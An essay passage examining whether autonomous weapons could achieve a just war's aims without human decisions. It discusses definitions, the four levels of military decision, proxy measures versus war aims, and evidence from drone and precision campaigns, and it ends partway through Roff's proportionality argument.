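# Whether autonomous weapons can achieve the objectives of a just war without human intervention

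## What must a just war achieve, and what would it mean to leave that to a weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Just war theory concerns when people may morally start a war, how they may fight it and how they should end it. Most writing that connects the two is about the fighting, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a farmer or judge how much harm an attack may cause to bystanders. But a state that goes to war justly does so to prevent or correct a wrong, and it hopes for a peace worth having afterwards. Whether weapons could bring that about without human intervention is a separate question, and it is hard to state without specifying the weapons, the interventions and what the war is supposed to achieve.

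### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is the US Defense Department's 2023 directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" here means attack). A weapon still qualifies if a supervisor can override it, as long as it can proceed without the supervisor. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, many states and many of the weapons' critics hold something close to it. The definition is broad enough to include landmines, missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, so armies have had autonomous weapons for decades.

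Some definitions are much narrower. For a time, the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had none. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood argue that no army could lawfully field a weapon that alters itself in this way, because nobody could test it properly beforehand, so the definition amounts to a ban before anyone has discussed the merits. Their objection has some force. The broad definition also suits a question about whole wars because it leaves open how clever the machine is.

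No treaty defines autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, reached consensus on a text that describes lethal autonomous weapons. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is not binding. In the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair of the expert group behind the text called it "a working characterization" and said that whether a system fits it depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that is given a class of targets and finds members of that class by itself; the chair contrasted this with a group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. In November the same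 states agreed on two more years of work to turn the text into an instrument but, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), left the instrument's legal force undecided. The term is disputed within countries too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that "no one can agree" on what it means even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons.

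A remotely operated drone does not count as autonomous on the standard view, because a person controls it. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) distinguishes such drones from autonomous weapons on the ground that a human chain of command decides whom to attack and when, even where a computer helps with the targeting. Other systems fall between the two because they analyse images or recommend a strike but leave the decision to fire to an operator. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) treats these as a separate category. People in the field often speak of a human "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire without one, "on the loop" when someone watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" when the weapon proceeds alone. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, classes a sentry gun that shoots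 at anything moving within an area as out of the loop because it picks its targets unaided, even though its commander can switch it off.

Much of the evidence about how populations respond to machines in war comes from drones piloted by people, so it applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy.

### What a just war is for

An example makes the moral conditions easier to see. Phillips discusses a 2015 case from the scholar Heather Roff, in which State A threatens, without justification, the territory or sovereignty of State D. Suppose State A then seizes a border province. State D has an autonomous force that hits its targets and obeys the laws of war. State D wants to regain the province and reach a lasting settlement, because the two states will still be neighbours after the war.

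The best-known part of just war theory, *jus ad bellum*, sets conditions for going to war. Phillips lists six. There must be a just cause, meaning a wrong whose prevention or correction justifies the war; here it is the seizure of the province. The cause also limits the war, since State D may recover its own land but not take State A's. Right intention means that State D fights for that cause and does not use it as a pretext, for instance to ruin a commercial rival. Proper authority means that the decision lies with a body entitled to make it for the people in whose name the army fights. On the common reading, this is the government of a recognised state that represents its citizens, so a frontier commander cannot start State D's war. Last resort rules out fighting if less violent means, especially diplomacy, would return the province. The war must also have a reasonable probability of success.

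The sixth condition is proportionality, which requires weighing the good the war as a whole would do against the harm. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Phillips counts only goods tied to the just cause in the war's favour, but counts every kind of foreseeable harm against it. Pulling State D's economy out of a slump would therefore not be a reason to fight, although likely damage to that economy would be a reason not to. Harm to the people of State A also counts against the war.

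A separate set of rules, *jus in bello*, governs the fighting, and its legal counterpart is international humanitarian law. Distinction confines attacks to combatants and military objectives. Necessity forbids force that serves no military purpose. Proportionality applies again, this time to each attack, and requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The law also requires feasible precautions to spare civilians.

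"Proportionality" refers to two tests, and people who argue about autonomous weapons do not always say which they mean. Suppose State D plans to destroy a bridge and expects the attack to kill two civilians. The attack-level test weighs those deaths against the military value of cutting the bridge. The war-level test weighs them, along with every other loss State D expects from the war, against the value of recovering the province. Being able to make the first comparison would not enable a machine to make the second.

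In recent decades philosophers have added two further sets of principles. *Jus ex bello* concerns whether and how to end a war already under way. If after three months of fighting State A offers to leave two thirds of the province, State D has to ask whether the remaining third is worth the lives that would be lost retaking it. It may not be, even though State D was right to go to war. *Jus post bellum* covers settlement, accountability and repair after a war. Someone has to set the border, return prisoners, decide who will answer for crimes on either side, and make the province habitable again.

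Together, the conditions give a fairly definite account of what a just war is for. The just cause supplies the aim. Proportionality and last resort limit the harm a state may accept or inflict in pursuing it. Probability of success permits a war only if it has some prospect of achieving that aim, so a hopeless war in a good cause is still wrong. The principles on stopping and on the aftermath add that holding the ground is not enough, because State D has not secured much if State A takes the province back two years later. A just war therefore aims to secure its just cause, with acceptable harm, in a just peace, meaning a settlement that protects what the war was about and that the former enemies can live with. "Can live with" is a modest standard. As Phillips observes, justice does not require anyone to appease the side in the wrong straight away, and State A may resent the border for years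 but still stop contesting it.

Proper authority and right intention are harder to fit into this account. They concern who decided on the war and why, and two wars could differ in these respects yet end with the same border, death toll and treaty. Philosophers disagree over whether proper authority matters in itself or only because wars begun without it tend to turn out badly. Either way, a list of good results may not include everything that makes a war just.

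### Three claims about what is wrong

Critics of autonomous weapons make three different claims, often in the course of a single argument.

One claim is that the weapons cannot fight lawfully because they will mistake civilians for soldiers, fail to weigh each attack's harm properly against its advantage, or behave in ways that nobody could foresee. This claim dominates official debate. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office questioned, before the November conference, whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires. The diplomats' September text also focuses on the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that late changes narrowed the text's scope from international law to international humanitarian law and cut a reference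 to ethical considerations.

Another claim is that the weapons could fight lawfully and still fail to achieve the war's aims. State D's force might hit only soldiers and military stores, yet leave State D with an unending border war, or with a province whose inhabitants no longer want to rejoin it. Roff makes a version of this claim, arguing that autonomous weapons would make a peaceful settlement less likely and so undermine the proportionality of the war as a whole.

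The remaining claim is about justice, and it would hold even if the war succeeded. The war might regain the province with bearable losses and lead to a lasting peace, yet still lack something that justice requires, perhaps because no person or body entitled to decide on it ever did.

These claims need different kinds of support. Tests and battlefield records help show whether a weapon can comply with the law, and better engineering could change the answer. Whether lawful attacks lead to a settlement depends on how enemies, populations and governments react. Accuracy might well help, but it can't guarantee a settlement. Performance data has no bearing on the claim about justice, because that claim is made on the assumption that the weapons perform well. Someone can also accept one claim and reject another. Phillips, for example, finds Roff's argument from proportionality unconvincing but argues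 that autonomous weapons can conflict with proper authority however well they fight.

The complaint that "nobody would be accountable" may contain three separate objections. It may mean that courts could not punish war crimes, which is a worry about law. It may mean that State A's people will refuse a settlement if nobody on the other side answers for their dead, which is a worry about the peace. Or it may mean that killing for which no one answers is wrong whatever its consequences. Answering one of these objections does little to answer the others.

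Assuming that State D's force is accurate and lawful sets the legal claim aside. The assumption is generous, and no evidence from current wars establishes it. It is still useful, because if the weapons would fail to achieve a just war's aims even then, or would achieve them by sacrificing something else that justice requires, improving how well they fight will not solve the problem.

### Four levels of decision

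"Without human intervention" is as ambiguous as "proportionality". Somebody always builds the weapon and switches it on, so every war involves human decisions. Wars differ in which decisions people can still make after that. Human intervention here means a decision by a person that can change what the weapons do, and people can make such decisions at four levels.

| Level | The decision | In State D's war |
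|---|---|---|
| Target | Which person, vehicle or building to attack, and when | Whether to fire on a lorry approaching a river crossing |
| Operation | Which objective to give a force, where, and for how long | Whether to take the crossing tonight or block the road behind it |
| Campaign | How operations should combine to reach the war's aim | Whether to cut off the garrison, storm the provincial capital or strike inside State A |
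| Start and end of the war | Whether to fight, which terms to accept, when to stop | Whether the seizure warrants war, and whether to take two thirds of the province as a settlement |

The official definitions of an autonomous weapon describe what it does with a target. The December 2025 draft from the convention's expert group, CCW GGE (2025), described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". It added that having an operator set the parameters of the targets does not by itself exclude a weapon from this description. The wording has changed since, but it still concerns how the weapon handles targets. A weapon can therefore be fully autonomous by any of these definitions while generals plan every operation and a cabinet decides when to make peace. That arrangement is very different from a war without human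 intervention, and an argument against one may carry little weight against the other.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, urge lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. The four levels are one way to make that question more specific, though decisions at one level can affect another. If State D's force returns fire at the border within seconds, and State A's force fires back, a series of target decisions may determine whether there is a war before any minister has heard of the exchange. Near the end of a war, a strike on the wrong convoy can likewise cause a ceasefire to collapse.

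Phillips distinguishes two ways of deploying autonomous weapons, both of which he finds implicit in the work of Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends such weapons. In the first, military personnel send the weapons out during a war with a given objective, and the weapons determine how to carry it out. In the second, the weapons are in place before any war, with no particular objective, and determine whom to engage, when, where and how. Phillips's example of the second is a system that determines when to retaliate against a surprise nuclear attack.

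Phillips also imagines a case closer to recent counter-terrorism. One part of a system sifts intelligence about armed groups abroad and identifies an imminent threat that diplomacy cannot avert. Another part captures some people and kills others, with as little harm to civilians as possible. The system may notify the people who run the rest of the army, but they have no time to respond and could not change its course if they did. He deliberately makes the case ideal, with a real threat, discriminating force, and no deaths on the side that owns the weapons.

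In the case of the province, the difference is how the war begins. If State D's cabinet decides that the seizure warrants war, chooses when to start it and orders the force to recover the province, it has delegated the choice of targets and perhaps of operations. If the force was already patrolling the border with standing permission to act, it may detect State A's columns crossing and start fighting on its own, and the cabinet then learns that the country is at war. The two deployments could look identical at the river crossing. Roff's objection concerns weapons that a state plans to use in a war it has chosen to fight, whereas Phillips's worry about authority concerns weapons that begin the fighting.

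Phillips doesn't specify who ends the war in either deployment. A cabinet that sends the force out with an objective might keep the power to recall it, or might be unable to stop it before it has taken the last village. Control is similarly unsettled at the campaign level, where a state could start a war by an ordinary vote, let machines conduct it and keep only the right to stop it. That mixed case is at least as easy to imagine as the nuclear one.

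### What fielded systems do in 2026

The reports of 2026 show weapons selecting specific targets without a person. The best documented case comes from Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. On 6 July a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others, none of which had a radio link back to their operators. The operators had chosen the place to attack, a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, but the drone's software selected what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, but it includes wreckage in which investigators found cameras and a small commercial computer with the targeting code still readable,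 and no antenna through which anyone could have flown the drone.

That remains unusual. On both sides, an operator normally finds and designates the target, and software takes over for the last seconds of flight, when jamming often cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the decision to use the technology. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut off from their operators found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. His claim is weaker evidence than wreckage would be. Defensive systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome also work at this level, against incoming missiles and rockets. *Warfare* notes that people may be able to control these systems, but no person can monitor and react as fast as the machine.

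No machine in these accounts chooses the operation, directs a campaign, or starts or stops a war. American forces used AI-assisted systems against Iran early in 2026, when US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but even assistance at that pace does not hand the campaign over to a machine. These accounts do not rule out that an army has gone further, because public information does not always establish how far people were involved in even a single attack, as Anews points out.

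## Can a series of accurate attacks achieve a war's aims?

The weapons that armies use in 2026 pick out particular targets within limits that people have set. Heather Roff, who devised the case of State A and State D, worried about machines that would set those limits too. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), she complains that people who argue about these weapons mostly ask whether a machine can spare civilians, and overlook how armies draw up lists of targets. She calls making these lists "inherently strategic" and argues that handing the task to a machine would undermine existing command structures and make the people in them redundant, which gives both prudential and moral reasons for caution. Her later claim, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015), that autonomous weapons would make peace harder to negotiate does not depend on who draws up the list.

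### From a political aim to a target list

A bridge's military value depends on the attacker's plan. If State D wants to trap State A's garrison in the province, it gains a good deal by destroying the bridge behind the garrison, but if it wants the garrison to go home, it should leave the bridge standing. The plan, in turn, depends on what State D wants from the war. It has reason to let the garrison leave if it wants its province back with few deaths and a neighbour willing to sign a treaty, but not if it wants to cripple State A's army for a generation. Anyone who ranks the bridge against other targets therefore takes a view, at least implicitly, on both the plan and the aim.

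Western armies build this dependence into their procedures. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on military courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe how NATO chooses targets. NATO's political council first decides that military intervention is necessary, then states the objectives, the end state it wants and some broad sets of permitted targets. The commander of the joint force turns this guidance into military objectives and then into separate tasks. Staffs work out which targets would serve each task, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves a list and assigns the attacks to units, which plan and carry them out. Finally, assessors report on the effects, and the commander may revise the objectives. A weapon that finds and fires at a target is used in the fifth of the process's six phases,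 when units plan and carry out the attacks.

Much of the earlier work is studying how the enemy's assets fit together. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery. A strike on the wrong part could start a large fire, endanger people living nearby and ruin the plant, and the attacker might end up paying for the damage. Shutting the refinery down by nonlethal means might serve the campaign better, but NATO is short of the specialists needed to plan it. Analyzing a whole system of targets can take many months. Before a target goes on the final list, staffs also ask whether attacking it fits the desired end state, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone.

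A weapon could pass every test of accuracy even if its designers had considered none of those questions. *Autonomous weapons* (Roff, 2015) points out that a precision bomb is precise only in hitting a spot that a person has chosen. Precision is also different from proportionality, which *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) describes as a judgement about context, not a property of a weapon.

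The value of a target depends on a plan, and the plan depends on a political aim. A machine that is given neither a plan nor a list of targets can choose targets well only by making its own judgements about the plan and the aim. Software that ignores the plan attacks as if every tank or bridge were equally worth destroying. This is a good argument, but it does not establish that a machine would judge strategy badly, which depends on how capable the machine is. It also does not establish that a machine makes a strategic judgement every time it selects a target, because people may have made that judgement already.

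### When the measure replaces the aim

Software needs a goal it can measure its progress towards. "State A accepts the old border and keeps to it" is a poor candidate, because nobody can observe the result until late in the war, or say with much confidence which attacks contributed to it. A sensor can register a destroyed tank within seconds. The designers therefore have a reason to give the machine a countable goal, such as targets destroyed or ground held, and hope that the war's aim follows. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this substitution problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. Destroyed tanks and recovered territory usually go together, since an army with fewer tanks is easier to push back. But a machine that searches for the plan that destroys the most tanks may find one that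 recovers very little territory.

Suppose State A has a garrison of 5,000 soldiers, and State D's force can lawfully either close the only road out or leave it open. If it closes the road, the garrison fights on for six weeks, loses 3,000 soldiers and 250 vehicles, and surrenders. If it leaves the road open, the garrison withdraws after eight days, having lost 400 soldiers and 40 vehicles. Closing the road is about six times as good when measured by vehicles destroyed, but much worse for State D's aim, which is to regain the province with acceptable losses and live beside State A afterwards.

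The designers might switch the measure to the amount of ground held, which would favour the open road. The force then reaches the border and calculates that holding a line of hills on State A's side would make its gains more secure. It takes the hills with accurate attacks on soldiers and military stores, and State D now occupies land it has no claim to. State A's government had been ready to give up the province, but it cannot give up its own hills and survive, so State D loses the settlement even though its force has won every engagement.

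State D should have forbidden its force to cross the border. But somebody has to foresee each way the force could satisfy the measure without serving the aim, or notice in time that it has done so, and that requires understanding the aim itself. Adding rules helps with the failures the designers thought of, but a long war tends to produce others.

Armies run by people have the same difficulty. Ekelhof imagines an airfield attack in a campaign meant to make a regime look unable to protect its population. Assessors can find out fairly easily whether the attack destroyed a plane, but they can hardly measure a change in popular attitudes until people begin to behave differently. Even then, it is very hard to judge what the attacks achieved. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

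The Vietnam War is the standard historical case. The American command under General William Westmoreland tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies could replace them. With no front line to advance, it relied heavily on counts of enemy dead to judge its progress. The counts were unreliable. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam and found that 61 per cent thought the counts were often inflated. An autonomous force with good sensors might count the dead more accurately.

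Even an accurate count of enemy dead would have been a poor measure of who was winning the Vietnam War. North Vietnam's leaders accepted losses that American planners had expected to break them. Their side also started most of the firefights, so it could reduce its losses by fighting less. In the Tet offensive of 1968 it lost tens of thousands of soldiers, yet within two months President Johnson had limited the bombing of the North and given up his campaign for re-election. Harry Summers, an American colonel, later recalled telling a North Vietnamese colonel in 1975 that the North Vietnamese had never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. The man replied that this might be so but was also irrelevant.

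The Vietnam War is evidence against trusting people to keep a war's aim in view. American commanders measured progress by body counts for years, although many distrusted the figures. A defender of autonomous weapons could add that an explicit score is easier to correct than a habit that has spread through an army, and Ukraine offers some support for this. Its drone units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for equipment. In 2025, officials doubled the points for killing an infantryman and gave far more for capturing one alive, because Ukraine needs prisoners to trade for its own captured soldiers. Officials could correct the score quickly because it was written down, but they still had to know what the country wanted from the war to see that it needed correcting.

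### What precise force has achieved

The closest evidence comes from campaigns in which people used precise weapons or took recommendations from software. People always chose the aims in these campaigns, and usually the targets too, so the evidence can help show how much accurate attacks achieve politically, but not how a machine would choose which attacks to make.

Attacks on the leaders of armed groups are a useful test, because the target is specific and researchers can follow what happens to the group. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which states killed or captured leaders. Groups that lost a leader collapsed no more often than such groups ordinarily do, and large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost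 a leader did tend to end sooner, but the effect depended on their age. Losing a leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end, whereas after about twenty years the loss may have made no difference.

These comparisons could make the attacks look less effective than they are, because governments may go after the leaders of the groups that give them the most trouble. Patrick Johnston tried to avoid this problem in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. He studied 118 attempts during campaigns against insurgents. After a success, the campaign was more likely to end soon, the government was more likely to win, and insurgent attacks were more likely to decline.

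Johnston's design is the most persuasive of the three on cause and effect, so it is reasonable to think that killing leaders sometimes helps, particularly against young groups. But an organisation can end without a settlement. The United States killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaida in Iraq, in 2006, and in 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed the two men who had succeeded him. The same organisation, by then called Islamic State, captured Mosul in 2014. The governments that won in Johnston's data had also governed territory, negotiated and used ground troops.

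*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), by Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, examined a longer campaign by comparing American drone strikes with militant violence in Pakistan's tribal areas between 2007 and 2011. Strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer attacks on tribal elders. The data could not show whether the strikes also drew new recruits to the militants.

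Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), estimated that the drone programme reduced insurgent attacks in the affected area by about nine to thirteen a month, and casualties by 51 to 86. They attributed much of this to surveillance, because militants who feared detection changed how they moved and communicated. Mir had argued in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018) that such a campaign works when a state knows the local population in detail and can act on that knowledge quickly. On his account, accurate missiles are of limited use without extensive human organisation to support them.

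The gains did not last. The strikes stopped in 2018, and the Pakistani Taliban recovered, helped by the Afghan Taliban's victory across the border in 2021. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2025* records 1,081 deaths from terrorism in Pakistan in 2024, 45 per cent more than the year before. It would be unfair to blame the drone programme for all of this, but the strikes seem to have suppressed violence while they continued and not to have resolved the conflict that produced it.

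Ukraine better supports the view that accurate attacks can serve a just cause. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The drones did this damage even though 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe calculated in *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (2026) that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced by only 15 to 70 metres a day.

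Ukraine's drones, along with mines, artillery and fortifications, have helped slow Russia's invasion considerably, which is a strategic achievement for a country whose first aim is to avoid conquest. But by the end of 2025 the drones had not recovered the occupied land or brought Russia to acceptable terms, which were also Ukrainian aims, and Russian drones made it dangerous for Ukrainian troops to counterattack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia. The two governments met in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners and bodies, but not to a ceasefire.

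The war in Gaza illustrates how software can increase the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'* (2024) that another system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army disputed this account and said that its analysts must verify targets independently. The accuracy and lawfulness of the attacks are so heavily disputed that the war's results do not show what an ideally discriminating force would achieve.

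Israel's declared aims included destroying Hamas as a military and governing organisation and bringing the hostages home. It killed most of the group's senior commanders, but the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said in January 2025 that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. When a ceasefire began that October, Hamas still controlled the part of Gaza outside Israeli lines. Israeli forces had rescued eight living hostages, while negotiated releases had freed well over a hundred. Military pressure may have helped make those deals possible, as Israeli ministers argued, but people still had to negotiate them, and striking more targets could not have replaced the negotiations.

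Across these campaigns, the evidence that accurate force can disrupt an enemy or hold it back is fairly strong, but the evidence that it produces a political settlement is much weaker. This supports the middle step of Roff's argument, because it suggests that connecting attacks to a war's aims takes continual work. It does not establish that only a person could do that work.

### Where accurate attacks are the whole task

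Missile defence is the hardest case for the argument. Suppose State D's only aim is to keep State A's missiles from hitting its towns. Each accurate interception directly achieves part of that aim. An incoming missile is worth destroying under almost any plan, and the number of missiles stopped is a good measure of success. Ekelhof leaves systems like the Phalanx gun and Iron Dome out of her analysis because armies do not go through an elaborate targeting process when they defend themselves against an immediate attack. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted domains than critics have usually admitted.

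Roff's claim is about the target lists that armies draw up through doctrine and planning. Missile defence would refute a claim about every choice of target, but it doesn't refute this narrower one. Her claim still leaves out an important class of weapons.

Even in rocket defence, people make some strategic choices beforehand. Iron Dome does not fire at rockets it calculates will land on open ground, so someone has decided which places to protect. When interceptors run short, someone has to decide whether to protect an airbase or a suburb first. Interception may also fail to achieve the just cause. Israel deployed Iron Dome in 2011 and fought further wars with armed groups in Gaza in 2012, 2014 and 2021. The system saved lives in those wars but did not end the rocket fire. If a state aims to remove the threat and not just survive it, interception gives it time to try other means.

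Holding a border is more difficult. If State D's force had been in place before the invasion, with orders to destroy any military vehicle that crossed, each accurate attack would have helped to keep the province. But a vehicle that crosses a border may be part of an invasion, a lost patrol or a deliberate provocation. In November 2015 Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Russia denied that the bomber had crossed the border and imposed trade and travel sanctions, which it began to lift only after Turkey's president expressed regret the following June. The attack was accurate, but whether it served Turkey's interests depended on how Russia would respond, which could not be determined from the aircraft's position.

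The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece, proposes that commanders let autonomous weapons fire most freely only where it is easy to tell enemies from everyone else. This is a sensible rule for protecting civilians, but it would not have helped Turkey much, because shooting down a bomber can have serious consequences even when the bomber is easy to identify. The limited-defence case works best when the aim is to stop an object from doing harm and stopping it has few other political effects. Missile interception usually meets both conditions, and border defence sometimes does. Retaking the province does not, because State D needs State A to accept the result.

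### Who has to supply the strategy

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply to Roff that rifles and guided missiles contain no strategy either, but can still serve a just cause because people supply the strategy. Ekelhof's account of NATO supports this, because commanders keep central control of the objectives and leave execution to lower units. People exercise control throughout the process, starting long before anyone launches a weapon. Ekelhof thinks autonomous technology could increase their control by helping them understand the situation better, although an army that introduced it carelessly could lose an unacceptable degree of control.

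Roff's later writing is surprisingly consistent with the reply. Meaningful human control is a contested standard for how much people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she writes that this control was always about processes and rules, since nobody has ever had physical control over an arrow or a missile after releasing it. She argues that the real dispute is over which authority people may delegate, and to what.

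The reply succeeds against a broad version of the argument. Suppose State D's cabinet decides to recover the province and go no further. Its generals leave the road open for the garrison to withdraw, and their staffs list forty gun positions whose loss would persuade it to do so. Autonomous weapons then find and destroy those positions. They select when to fire and from which direction, but they do not rank the targets or determine the purpose of the attacks. This arrangement may have other problems, but humans still set the strategy.

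The reply becomes weaker when a force receives an objective instead of a list, or acts alone for a long time. Roff and Moyes (2016) help to explain why in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper they wrote for diplomats in Geneva. Moyes runs Article 36, a British disarmament organisation. They apply the standard of human control to individual attacks, not to operational and strategic planning. But they also write that if users change their goal, control requires the system to be brought into line with the new goal, and people to be able to confirm that it has been.

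If State D gives its force six hours to destroy forty positions, the plan will probably still make sense at the end. But if it gives the force two weeks to clear a valley, State A may offer on the third day to withdraw from the valley in return for a truce. The strategy that people gave the force would then be out of date. Unless somebody can reach the force and change its task, accurate attacks will begin to work against the war's aim, even if the machines have no aims of their own.

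The argument therefore barely applies at the target level, as long as people have decided what attacking the targets should achieve. It begins to apply at the level of operations, once an autonomous force chooses its own objectives, ranks targets by what they contribute to the war, or acts for longer than anyone can expect its instructions to stay sound. It applies fully at the campaign level, because a machine that combines operations to reach the war's aim has to interpret that aim. When people send weapons out with an objective, as in one of Phillips's deployments, the extent of Roff's problem depends on how much they leave the weapons to decide, which might be only the route to a river crossing or might include whether to besiege a city.

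Armies may move up these levels without formally deciding to. In 2016 Roff told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, that weapons developers needed systems that could take on "more things and vaguer tasks". An order to keep a sector secure leaves open many more strategic choices than an order to destroy a named battery, even if official documents describe both as orders to attack military targets.

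Strategic judgement can also pass to software in an army without autonomous weapons. Ekelhof argues that the debate should concentrate on autonomous targeting, because people make so many of the important decisions before anyone uses a weapon. By one estimate she cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. If a program finds and ranks targets and proposes a hundred a day, but a pilot releases every bomb, no weapon in the process counts as autonomous under the standard definition. The program's ranking may still determine the course of the campaign unless the officers who approve the list have the time and authority to ask what the attacks are supposed to achieve.

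## Would fighting with autonomous weapons make a settlement harder to reach?

State D's war could fail if State A's people came to hate State D's way of fighting so much that no government of theirs could make peace. This could happen even if State D's staffs chose every target with a settlement in mind and its autonomous weapons destroyed those targets and nothing else. Roff makes this argument in her 2015 paper on proportionality and concludes that a state may not go to war if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons, even in the clearest case of defence against an unjust aggressor.

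Roff's argument depends on a way of adding up a war's goods and harms, and on two predictions about how people would react to the weapons. She concedes a good deal to the weapons' defenders, since she doesn't assume that the machines would kill civilians unlawfully or choose foolish targets.

### Self-defence when only machines are at risk

Roff restricts her case to a defence by machines alone, to see what justification State D has for killing State A's troops when none of its own soldiers are at risk. If State D sent soldiers as well, they could claim a right to protect their own lives, and that right would provide part of the justification.

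Roff argues that a state defending itself with machines has a weaker claim to self-defence than people tend to assume. An invading army usually endangers a state, its soldiers and its civilians together. Arguments for national defence draw much of their strength from individual self-defence, where a person may kill only to prevent a grave and imminent harm. When State A's troops fire on State D's machines, which cannot be killed, the immediate harm is damage to property, and Roff notes that American law does not let people kill one another merely to protect property. The danger to State D's population also becomes more distant, because the machines stand between it and the troops.

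Phillips finds this unconvincing because State D is fighting to keep its territory, not for the sake of its machines. Keeping the territory is therefore the good to weigh against the harms of the war. He seems to be right. Similarly, an army besieging a town threatens the residents as well as the wall that protects them.

Roff's doubt has more force if State A would annex the province, keep its schools and hospitals open, and leave alone anyone who did not resist. Philosophers disagree about whether State D may kill to prevent this. Some hold that a state has a value of its own that can justify killing in its defence. Others think that only threats to individual people can justify it, and they already have difficulty justifying killing to stop such an invasion. An all-machine defence makes this difficulty more obvious, because State D cannot point to any danger to its soldiers. But the difficulty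 also exists with human soldiers, since they would be in danger only because State D had sent them to resist.

For the sake of argument, Roff lets State D rely on its rights as a state. Those rights are then its only justification for war, so it must show that defending them is worth all the harm the war would do.

### Counting more than one round

Roff weighs a war by Hurka's rule, which counts every harm but only the goods tied to the just cause. Hurka explains in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) that the just causes can include more than correcting the wrong that started the war. Once State A has seized the province, State D may also count the benefits of weakening State A enough to prevent another attack and of deterring other states from similar attacks. Neither aim would have justified a war by itself. *Proportionality And Just Cause* (2014) points out that an aggressor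 may benefit from achieving its wrongful ends, but that this benefit cannot offset the harm to its victims.

Roff quotes Hurka's comparison of his rule to a "thumb pressed down on one side" of the scale, but she leaves out his next sentence, which suggests that there may be a compensating thumb on the other side. Hurka reasons that relevant goods seem to count however remote they are. If defending the province would deter a war fifty years from now, State D may count that too.

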